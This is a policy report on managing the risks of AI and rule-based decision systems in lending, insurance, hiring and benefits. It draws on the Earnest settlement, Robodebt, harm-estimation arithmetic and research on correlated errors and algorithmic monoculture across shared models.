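# Managing the risks of wider AI use in consequential decisions

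## How AI takes part in consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's work, money, housing, health, liberty or access to a service. Examples include an employer turning down a job applicant, a bank setting the interest rate on a loan, an insurer pricing a policy or refusing to pay for an operation, a hospital choosing which patients a specialist team sees first, and a public agency stopping a disability payment. Organisations have long used forms, points tables and ordinary software for this work. They now also use AI, including statistical models that estimate who will default on a loan and language models that summarise case files.

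Every AI system used in consequential decisions makes errors, and someone in the organisation, usually in a risk, compliance or operations team, has to find them and limit the harm. This gets harder as the organisation uses more systems. Two systems may apply different rules to the same person, and managers facing deadlines skip approval steps. Teams test for bias using different methods, so nobody sees a pattern that runs through all their results. A flaw in one widely used model can also cause errors in many kinds of decision at once.

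In this report, a decision system is software, with or without AI, that makes, scores, filters or recommends consequential decisions. A decision rule is the criterion that turns facts about a case into an outcome, such as a minimum credit score or the requirement that a nurse hold a current licence. People write some rules by hand, and models derive others from records of past cases. The definition of a decision system includes software without AI because many systems use both kinds of rule, and a single hand-written rule can refuse more people than the model used alongside it.

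### From filter to summary

AI can enter a decision at several points. It can filter cases, as when a recruiting tool removes applications that lack a qualification, so nobody at the employer reads them. It can score cases, for example by estimating each loan applicant's probability of default. It can recommend an outcome for a person to accept or reject, or it can decide outright, with the decision letter sent before anyone has looked at the file. It can also summarise, for example by condensing eighty pages of medical notes into one page for the clinician or claims handler who will decide.

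AI summaries can affect a decision even when the software proposes no outcome, because people who rely on a summary cannot weigh facts it leaves out. The US Department of Veterans Affairs counts a tool for summarising clinical data among its "high-impact" uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Uses with this federal label must meet minimum risk-management practices.

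One person's case often passes through several AI systems. When a surgeon in the United States proposes an operation, for example, a hospital model may already have scored the patient's risk of getting worse. The insurer then requires prior authorisation, which is its approval before the treatment is given. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises what 93 health insurers told regulators in 16 states about their use of AI. For prior authorisation alone, insurers mentioned tools that extract information from scanned clinical documents, tools that check whether records are complete, and tools that scan records to see whether the patient meets the clinical criteria. After the operation, more tools examine the billing codes and look for fraud.

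An early error in such a chain carries through to later steps, even if each tool has passed its own test. If the extraction tool records "no previous surgery" when the scanned page shows that the patient has had surgery, the criteria check relies on that error, and the nurse reviewing the case sees the same error on the screen.

### Errors and thresholds

A system that sorts people into two groups can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it flags by mistake, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed. Which error harms the person depends on what the system is meant to detect. If a lender uses a model to detect future defaulters, a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the lender refuses. If an employer uses a tool to detect suitable candidates, the error that harms the applicant is a false negative, because the tool misses someone suitable for the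 job.

Most scoring systems use a threshold to turn a score into an outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 900 would repay it and 100 would default, and the lender refuses everyone below a minimum score. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern.

| Minimum score | Would default, refused | Would repay, refused (false positives) | Would default, accepted (false negatives) | Would repay, accepted |
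|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 810 |
| 650 | 80 | 225 | 20 | 675 |

Raising the minimum score from 600 to 650 halves the number of bad loans, but the lender also refuses 135 more people who would have repaid. At either setting, most of the people refused would have repaid (90 of 150 at 600, and 225 of 305 at 650), because good borrowers far outnumber bad ones. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other, so whoever sets it is choosing who bears the mistakes. Each new use of AI adds to the number of people who bear them.

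Wrongful approvals are also easier to detect than wrongful refusals. A lender can see a default in its accounts, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing in its own records shows the mistake. The same is true when an employer doesn't interview a good candidate. An organisation that learns only from the errors it can see will tend to set its thresholds for approval too high.

### Release approval and case review

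Release approval is the sign-off an organisation requires before it puts a decision system into use, changes it or extends it. Approvers look at the system as a whole, including what data went into it, how often it errs and for whom, and where its threshold is set. Case review is a person's check of one decision that a system has made or recommended. The reviewer looks only at that case and may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

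Approving a system for release and reviewing individual cases catch different problems. A reviewer with the file can see that an applicant's income dipped for a year because of cancer treatment, which the people who approve a release cannot foresee. But only a test of the whole system will show that a model marks down the graduates of certain colleges across ten thousand applications, because a loan officer who reads thirty files a day has no way of noticing the pattern.

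Organisations also allow exceptions, which are recorded permissions to depart from a rule or an approval requirement. Without the record, nobody can later tell whether someone decided to allow the departure or staff had just stopped following the rule.

### How widely organisations use AI in these decisions

No official source counts the consequential decisions that involve AI. Surveys count the firms that use AI, and government inventories count its uses, so the available figures show how common the tools are but reveal little about how many people they affect.

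Finance has the best data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two of Britain's financial regulators, published their latest survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned that the mix of firms and the scope of the survey had changed. Much of that AI use does not involve decisions about customers. Operations and IT alone made up about 31% of the systems.

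*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of the financial firms in its worldwide survey were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk, and 57% for detecting fraud. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It told the industry in a letter that many were already trialling or introducing AI in claims triage and loan application processing, and that their governance had not kept pace (APRA, 2026).

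Of the 93 US health insurers, Humphreys counted 86 that were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. Fairly simple statistical models counted as AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) puts the share already using it at 84%. Among US hospitals, 71% used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. They used it most often to predict how inpatients' conditions would develop.

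Figures for employment are lower and patchier. In Germany, the Weizenbaum Institute's 2025 survey, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, found that 18% of the workplaces surveyed regularly used AI in personnel work and another 7% were piloting it. Personnel work includes tasks that involve no decisions about individuals. For example, Randstad (2025) found that 70% of German firms that use AI in recruiting use it to write job advertisements. Assessing staff performance, which does affect individuals, is a less common use. In a representative survey of 602 German firms in spring 2026, Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, found that 12% used AI for this and another 27% were open to it.

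The US federal inventory for 2025 is the fullest list of government AI uses, with 3,611 across 56 agencies. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

GovExec reported that disclosed government AI use rose 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave a lower figure. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 and told FedScoop that it had mostly changed what it reported. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the states, and the states run many of the country's benefit programmes.

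### Where assistance ends

Most organisations describe their AI as assistance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and full autonomy in 2%. The 2026 survey asked 105 firms about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Decision support was the most common use, at 80% of firms. Some 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reported that no more than 9% expected to be using agents within a year for sensitive steps such as approving outcomes for customers.

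Of the 76 health insurers selling individual plans that Humphreys counted, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations, and 9 to deny them. This difference makes sense because a wrong denial can deprive the patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Legislators have similarly restricted AI's role. The Kansas Legislative Research Department notes that under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician may make the final determination of medical necessity. Software that immediately approves the easy requests still affects everybody else, because it determines which patients wait for a decision.

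Employers may believe that an AI tool only assists their hiring decisions when it is in fact making them. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called on businesses to review their hiring tools (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). Its evidence, set out in *Recruitment rewired*, came from more than 30 employers. The ICO concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, which it defines as decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Most of the employers had believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding cannot show how common solely automated decisions are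 in British hiring. However, the employers with the most to hide were unlikely to volunteer, and many of those that did had still misjudged their own process.

Employers can easily mistake a filter that makes decisions for one that only assists them. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reported that employers use automation mostly to sift candidates early on. If a filter removes four hundred candidates and a manager chooses among the remaining twenty, the tool assists the manager's choice, but the four hundred rejections are automated decisions because the manager had no influence over them. The law firm Kingsley Napley concludes from the ICO's findings that a decision counts as automated if a person cannot genuinely influence the outcome.

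US federal agencies apply a looser test. A use is high-impact if AI serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies listed 110 uses separately as presumed high-impact but, on their own assessment, not high-impact, and many cited the principal-basis wording. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, objected that when software informs a person, it can be very hard to tell what the principal basis was. She thinks it is much easier to determine whether AI forms part of the process at all. Her test is better for deciding which systems deserve attention, but how much a reviewer can really change still needs to be checked case by case.

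### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), emphasized the company's AI models. Her office's court filing, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the terms and detailed allegations.

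Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, and no court ruled on them. Because the filing doesn't give approval rates by group or the number of people affected, it is much better evidence of how controls can fail than of how much harm followed.

It also uses "artificial intelligence model" for any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated decision-making in underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and at what price. Some of these models were simple. The one for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard. People picked the variables and guessed at weights that might predict default, and the software added up the points.

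An application went through three stages, which Earnest called prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. The first two included "knockout rules", thresholds that led to automatic refusal. An application that got past them received a score and a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate.

Human underwriters could then override the model. Written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but the state alleged that until 2018 underwriters made exceptions at their own discretion, on price as well as on approval. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice of recording them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the score indicated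 a higher rate, and a single manual adjustment could move an application above or below the threshold. Internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.

Until 13 September 2017, the scorecard included the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college from its former students' loan defaults. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore receive different scores because more former students of one applicant's college had defaulted. According to the state, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that does not mention race still disadvantages one racial group more than others.

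The longest-lasting practice was a knockout rule that used no model. Until 30 June 2023, it rejected every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder) at the prescreen stage. This happened before applicants had submitted a full application or anyone had considered whether they could repay, and underwriters had no discretion over the decision.

A working release approval might have caught some of this. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received any. The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or its human underwriting for fair lending problems. The filing gives no dates for these omissions.

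In 2019 Earnest launched a product for new student loans. The state alleged that Earnest designed the product's model, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. By then the company had removed the cohort default rate from the refinancing score, and the period of unapproved overrides was over. The state did not specify in its filing which years' decisions the new model copied, but it tied the copying to both of those older practices. A model built to reproduce past decisions treats them as correct answers, so it can match them almost perfectly, including their mistakes.

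It was hard for applicants to notice any of this. US law entitles a refused borrower to specific reasons, but Earnest's staff chose those reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables used in the score, and when the true reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application without knowing how it had reached its decision.

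Besides the payment, the settlement requires Earnest to:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair, and a way for staff to report concerns about bias without repercussions;
- test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair lending problems every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, and a similar one of knockout rules;
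- document underwriting decisions, whether a model or a person made them, and keep the records for four years;
- train its human underwriters in fair lending law and put controls on their overrides;
- give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons.

Earnest had 180 days from the filing to review its own compliance, 90 more to correct what it found and 60 more to report to the Attorney General, with annual reports for three years after that. It may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any model. It must drop the green-card rule if it is still in use and ensure that no underwriting model reproduces it. Deleting the line of code would not be enough, since a model trained on years of automatic refusals could relearn the rule.

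## Estimating the risk that each expansion adds

Whenever an organisation adds a decision system, or extends one to new cases, it can roughly estimate how many people the change will harm:

people harmed = decisions per year × rate of wrong adverse decisions × years that the fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an insurer's claims tool handles 50,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, which harms 1,000 people every year the insurer uses it. A faulty update then raises the rate to 10%, and nobody notices for three months. In that time the tool handles 12,500 claims and wrongly refuses about 1,000 more people than it would have without the fault. If the insurer had caught the fault after two weeks, there would have been about 150 extra refusals.

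These people do not all suffer equally, so each count needs a weight for severity. If the organisation gives a refund that arrives a week late a weight of 1, and a wrongly stopped disability payment a weight of 50, then 100 stopped payments count as much as 5,000 late refunds. Nobody can measure such weights, but writing them down lets other people argue with them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) borrows two useful questions from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin: how many people and opportunities depend on a decision point, and how strictly does it bind? A filter that bars people outright binds more strictly than a score that a manager may ignore.

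The error rate is usually the hardest number to find, because wrongful refusals leave little trace. One way to estimate it is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of refusals again from the original documents, without seeing the system's answer. If they reverse 12 out of 300, about 4% of refusals are wrong, though a sample of this size leaves a plausible range of roughly 2% to 7%. If the system refuses 30% of applicants, wrong refusals make up about 1.2% of all its decisions.

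### Comparing with the process that the system replaces

The staff who made these decisions before also made mistakes, so the harm that an expansion adds is the harm from the new system's mistakes minus the harm from theirs. If staff wrongly refuse 6% of applicants and a new system wrongly refuses 4%, the switch results in 2,000 fewer wrongful refusals per 100,000 applications.

But organisations often automate to decide more cases. If a benefits agency's staff can check only 20,000 claims a year for fraud, and they wrongly accuse 6% of those claimants, they harm 1,200 people. A system that checks all 100,000 claims and wrongly accuses 4% of claimants harms 4,000, more than three times as many, even though its error rate is a third lower.

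For this comparison, the organisation also has to measure the old process before retiring it. Hiring is unusual in having a good public benchmark. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 14 language models, with 24,024 paired postings for each. The direction of both racial and gender bias changed between generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the models from 2024 onwards either showed no gender gap or favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. An employer that compared its recruiters with the older model would have learned very little about the newer ones, so it has to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes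 the model.

### Ten systems and one flaw

Estimating each system's risk separately works well enough until several systems depend on the same model. In a simplified example, an organisation has ten decision systems that each make 100,000 decisions a year, and every decision concerns a different person. Each system has a 5% chance per year of developing a flaw that makes it wrongly refuse 20% of its cases, and nobody catches the flaw until the year ends.

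Suppose each of ten systems has a 5% chance of a flaw that would harm 20,000 people. The expected harm is 1,000 people per system, or 10,000 for all ten. The total is the same if all ten systems run on one shared model. A shared model is one model, or one supplier's product, that several systems depend on. There is then a single 5% chance of a flaw that harms 200,000 people, which again gives an expected harm of 10,000.

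The averages match, but the years they describe look very different:

| People wrongly refused in the year | Chance if flaws are independent | Chance with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 31.5% | 0% |
| 40,000 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 60,000 to 180,000 | 1.2% | 0% |
| 200,000 | practically 0% | 5% |

If the systems' flaws are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one system fails in a given year. The organisation gets used to moderate failures and learns to repair them. If the systems share a model, the organisation will probably go many years without a failure and then face one ten times larger. A team that can reopen 20,000 cases a year could correct one system's failure within a year, but would need ten years to reopen 200,000.

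An eleventh system raises the expected harm by 1,000 people, whether its flaws are independent of the others or it runs on the shared model. If its flaws are independent, the chance of at least one failure rises from 40% to 43%. If it runs on the shared model, the chance of failure stays at 5% and the worst case grows to 220,000 people. A reviewer who looks only at the new system will produce the same estimate in both cases, so the reviewer also has to ask which other systems use the same model.

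Sharing one model has advantages. A single repair fixes a flaw everywhere, and the model can get all the testing effort that ten would have divided between them. If that effort cut the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2%, the expected number of people harmed would fall from 10,000 to 4,000, although the worst case would still be 200,000.

The example also assumed that the ten systems deal with different people. If the same 100,000 people pass through all ten, and the shared flaw affects the same fifth each time, 20,000 people receive ten wrong refusals each. This is probably worse than 200,000 people receiving one each, because someone refused once can try elsewhere.

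### How a better shared model can produce worse decisions

Shared models can also do harm when nothing has broken. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when competing firms all adopt the same algorithm, the quality of their decisions taken together can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than anything each firm had before. ("Monoculture" is an analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop.)

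In the basic set-up, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. An example with invented numbers shows how the result arises. There are three candidates, two good and one poor, and each employer can rely on its own recruiters or buy the same ranking software as its rival.

| Method | Puts the poor candidate first | Second | Last |
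|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's own recruiters | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Shared software | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The two good candidates are equally likely to appear in either order. The software is more accurate for an employer acting alone, since its first choice is good 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the recruiters. If a rival has already hired one of the good candidates, the software ranks the other above the poor one 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the recruiters.

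If both employers use the software, they hire the top two names on a single list, so the poor candidate gets a job unless ranked last. The poor candidate is hired 50% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first employer hires the poor candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second employer chooses between the poor candidate and the remaining good one, and its recruiters pick the poor one 35% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points, so the poor candidate gets a job 48% of the time.

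Independent recruiters do slightly better because the second employer assesses the candidates afresh. With shared software, the second employer just takes the next candidate on the same list, which may already contain a mistake.

The employers still have good reason to buy the software. When both use recruiters, each has a 24% chance of hiring the poor candidate. If only one switches to the software, its chance falls to 17% and its rival's rises to almost 26%. The rival can then lower its own chance by switching too, which leaves both at 25%. This is worse than where they started, but neither can improve its chance by being the only one to go back to recruiters.

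The known losses of this kind are small. In one three-candidate case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, sharing lowered each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings, and in one standard statistical model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. An algorithm far more accurate than the recruiters leaves everyone better off. For an organisation deciding whether to standardise on one model, this loss is therefore a smaller concern than a flaw that hits all its systems in the same week.

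### How often different systems fail the same people

An organisation's systems more often share components, such as training data or a foundation model (an underlying general-purpose model), than run as ten identical copies of one model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the effect of such sharing. They compared the number of people whom every model in a group failed with the number expected if the models erred independently. For example, two independent models that each fail 10% of people should both fail about 1%. If they both fail the same 4%, the overlap is four times what chance would produce.

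The researchers trained groups of models on German credit records and US census data. In some groups every model learned from the same examples, and in others each learned from separate examples drawn from the same source. Sharing the examples generally increased the overlap but hardly changed the error rates, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages would have missed much of it.

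Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. In the image tests, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models built on the same foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. How they adapted the foundation model to each task also made a considerable difference. A shared foundation model is a reason to test two products together, but it isn't enough to predict how often they will fail together.

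Errors also overlap between commercial products from different companies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on 11 datasets of text, images and speech, with three systems for each task. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings wrong. All three failed on the same 13% of recordings, compared with the less than 3% expected if their errors had been independent.

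Improvements did little for the cases that every system got wrong. These made up 27% of the mistakes that an improving system could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. From 2020 to 2021, Amazon's tool for judging the sentiment of Chinese restaurant reviews became more accurate overall. But among the reviews that both rival systems got wrong, it corrected 78 of its mistakes and made 78 new ones. None of these tasks is a consequential decision, but a loan applicant whom every lender's model misjudges could likewise gain nothing when the models become more accurate on average.

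#### Language models

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that this agreement may increase as models improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

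*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

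In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested how often different language models reject the same job applicants. They gave ten models from ten providers a vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which one to call for interview. They repeated this across 76 occupations, changing names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. This happened to 5.6% of candidates when the models had only had their initial training on large amounts of text, and to 17.3% with the finished versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions.

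Most of the increase came from the finished models agreeing on who was better qualified, which employers would want. But the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older candidates during the further training. The models were fairly small, with weights anyone can download, and they read short structured profiles instead of full CVs, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in real recruitment.

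#### Evidence from real hiring

A few suppliers serve a large share of the hiring market. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one supplier, HireVue. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They also obtained records from another supplier, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics' models use the results to recommend whom an employer should consider.

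Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. Four independent screenings at the average rejection rate of 42% would all reject only about 3% of people, but this comparison is rough because rates differed between positions. When the researchers used each position's own rate, they also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

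They then applied the same test to the 108 companies in the Kline experiment, which did not all depend on one screening supplier. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is the best evidence so far that a common supplier makes rejections overlap in practice. However, pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so its models shared input data as well as a supplier. If an applicant played badly because of a fever, that result could affect every application pymetrics screened during that period.

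Forty-two pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company. Few people applied to two employers that used the same model, but those who did received the same score twice and probably believed they had two separate chances.

#### Shared errors and hard cases

Some of this overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for everyone. Two doctors who have never met may both miss the same faint shadow on an X-ray. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the estimated excess agreement between models can shrink almost to zero, depending on how the analyst assumes independent models would behave and which models and questions the analyst includes. Toups and colleagues could reproduce their own results without any link between the systems, but only by assuming that about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they thought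 rather extreme.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on photographs of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' excess overlap was largest for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' did not differ significantly by skin tone.

The reason systems fail on the same cases makes no difference to a person they all refuse, but it matters to an organisation choosing a remedy. If its models fail on the same cases because they learned from the same data, a model trained differently might help. If the cases are hard, another model will probably fail on them too, and the organisation needs better information about the person.

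### Whether a shared model leaves more people out

Raghavan, who helped to prove the 2021 result, has since defended shared models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden argue that a shared model need not exclude more people than varied models would. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate whom one employer ranks second may well get the next job, because the first choice is no longer available.

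Kim and colleagues build on *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), a theoretical paper by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which found that shared scores hurt employers but have mixed effects on applicants. Kim and colleagues found the same in simulations with real CVs. When 30 firms filled one job each from 60 applicants, those who got jobs were happiest with them if all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find work when the firms shared a model, compared with seven times when the firms chose at random. A shared model therefore gives less advantage to people who are able to apply everywhere.

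The argument works because employers keep hiring until they have filled their jobs. It can fail when the number of places isn't fixed. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants, with no limit on interviews per applicant. Even when the firms chose their models at random from a varied set, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the 20 rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, but the models' rankings still concentrated the interviews on fewer people.

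Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a set threshold, more people find work when the firms' algorithms differ than when they are the same. They reply that this assumes there are more jobs when the algorithms differ. This is a strong answer for hiring. They extend it to lending by saying that creditors have, "to a first approximation", a fixed amount of money to lend, but they offer no lending data.

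Suppose two lenders each use the minimum score of 600 from the table in the first section. Of 1,000 applicants, each lender refuses 90 of the 900 who would repay and accepts 40 of the 100 who would default. If both use the same score, they refuse the same 90 reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, only about 9 of the 900 are refused by both, but the number of defaulters who obtain at least one loan rises from 40 to 64.

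If each lender had a fixed amount to lend, it would lower its minimum score until it had lent all the money, so a shared score would shut out roughly as many people as two separate scores. A small lender short of funds may behave like this, but a bank that can raise more money and lends to anyone who passes its minimum score does not, so this argument largely fails for the bank's applicants.

It fails completely for fraud flags that trigger automatic penalties and for benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. A benefits agency doesn't have to accuse a fixed number of people each year, so if a flawed model flags 20,000 innocent claimants, nobody else escapes a penalty as a result. The number of penalties is limited only if investigators must review each flag before anything happens to the claimant, because they can open only so many cases. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and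 criminal justice to future work because these have a different structure.

Errors matter even in hiring, where they don't change the total number of jobs. If a flaw in the AI system wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants, others get those jobs, but the organisation has still made 20,000 wrong decisions and may have to answer for each one.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt recovery scheme, now known as Robodebt, with no limit on how many people it could accuse. The scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply payslips or other proof, the software divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

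This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The software treated that A$1,000 as hidden income and calculated a debt.

Robodebt was a data-matching program that did not use AI. It had one bad decision rule, and the software applied that rule as its designers intended, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether the code worked. The department said its checks had increased from about 20,000 a year, when staff did much of the work, to about 20,000 a week.

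In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a class action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. That is about 100,000 people a year for more than four years. The government had collected about A$751 million of the debts from about 381,000 of these people.

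Much of the damage came from the long delay, which happened despite warnings. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method on other people until November 2019, when it conceded the point in a Federal Court case. An organisation that uses the harm formula should therefore count the time until someone stops the system, which can be much longer than the time until someone notices the fault.

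### Ways to limit a shared failure

An organisation that depends on one model can add a second. In the ten-system example, suppose five systems move to another supplier's model. The expected number of people harmed stays at 10,000. If the two models' flaws are independent, the chance that all 200,000 people are refused falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance that exactly one model fails and harms 100,000 is 9.5%. If half of one model's flaws also affect the other, the chance that all 200,000 are refused is still 2.5%.

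How much a second model helps depends on how far its errors overlap with the first one's. The organisation can measure this before buying by running both models on the same past cases with known answers. If each model is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 6%, they will disagree on 8%, which staff can review. The first model will be wrong in half of those disagreements. The 6% that both models get wrong will pass without any warning. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts earlier research which found that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. It therefore makes sense to choose the second model partly for its disagreements with the first.

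Using models from different suppliers may do little to make decisions more varied. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated fifty companies that used language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose among twenty freight carriers. On the first day, models from all three suppliers chose the same carrier most often, and dividing the companies among the suppliers had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the business became. Choosing a freight carrier differs from judging a person, but the result is consistent with the other evidence on language models.

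Hedden and Raghavan suggest pooling many assessments into one combined score. In their simulations, the combined score beat both a single ordinary model and a set of separate ones. But they assumed that each assessment's errors were independent, and the 15 models that voted on Colombian law show that much of the benefit can be lost when errors overlap. Using different models also gives up some of the consistency that common rules provide.

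A fallback process lets the organisation switch a model off without stopping all decisions. It has to be large enough to cover all the systems that would fail together. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year makes about 400 each working day. If a caseworker can decide 20 cases a day, replacing one system takes 20 caseworkers, and replacing all ten systems takes 200. Few organisations have 200 trained caseworkers available. If the flaw only causes wrong refusals, the organisation can let approvals go through automatically and hold refusals for a caseworker to decide. If three in ten cases are refusals, this takes 60 caseworkers instead of 200. For benefits already being paid, the safest fallback is usually to keep paying until someone has checked the case.

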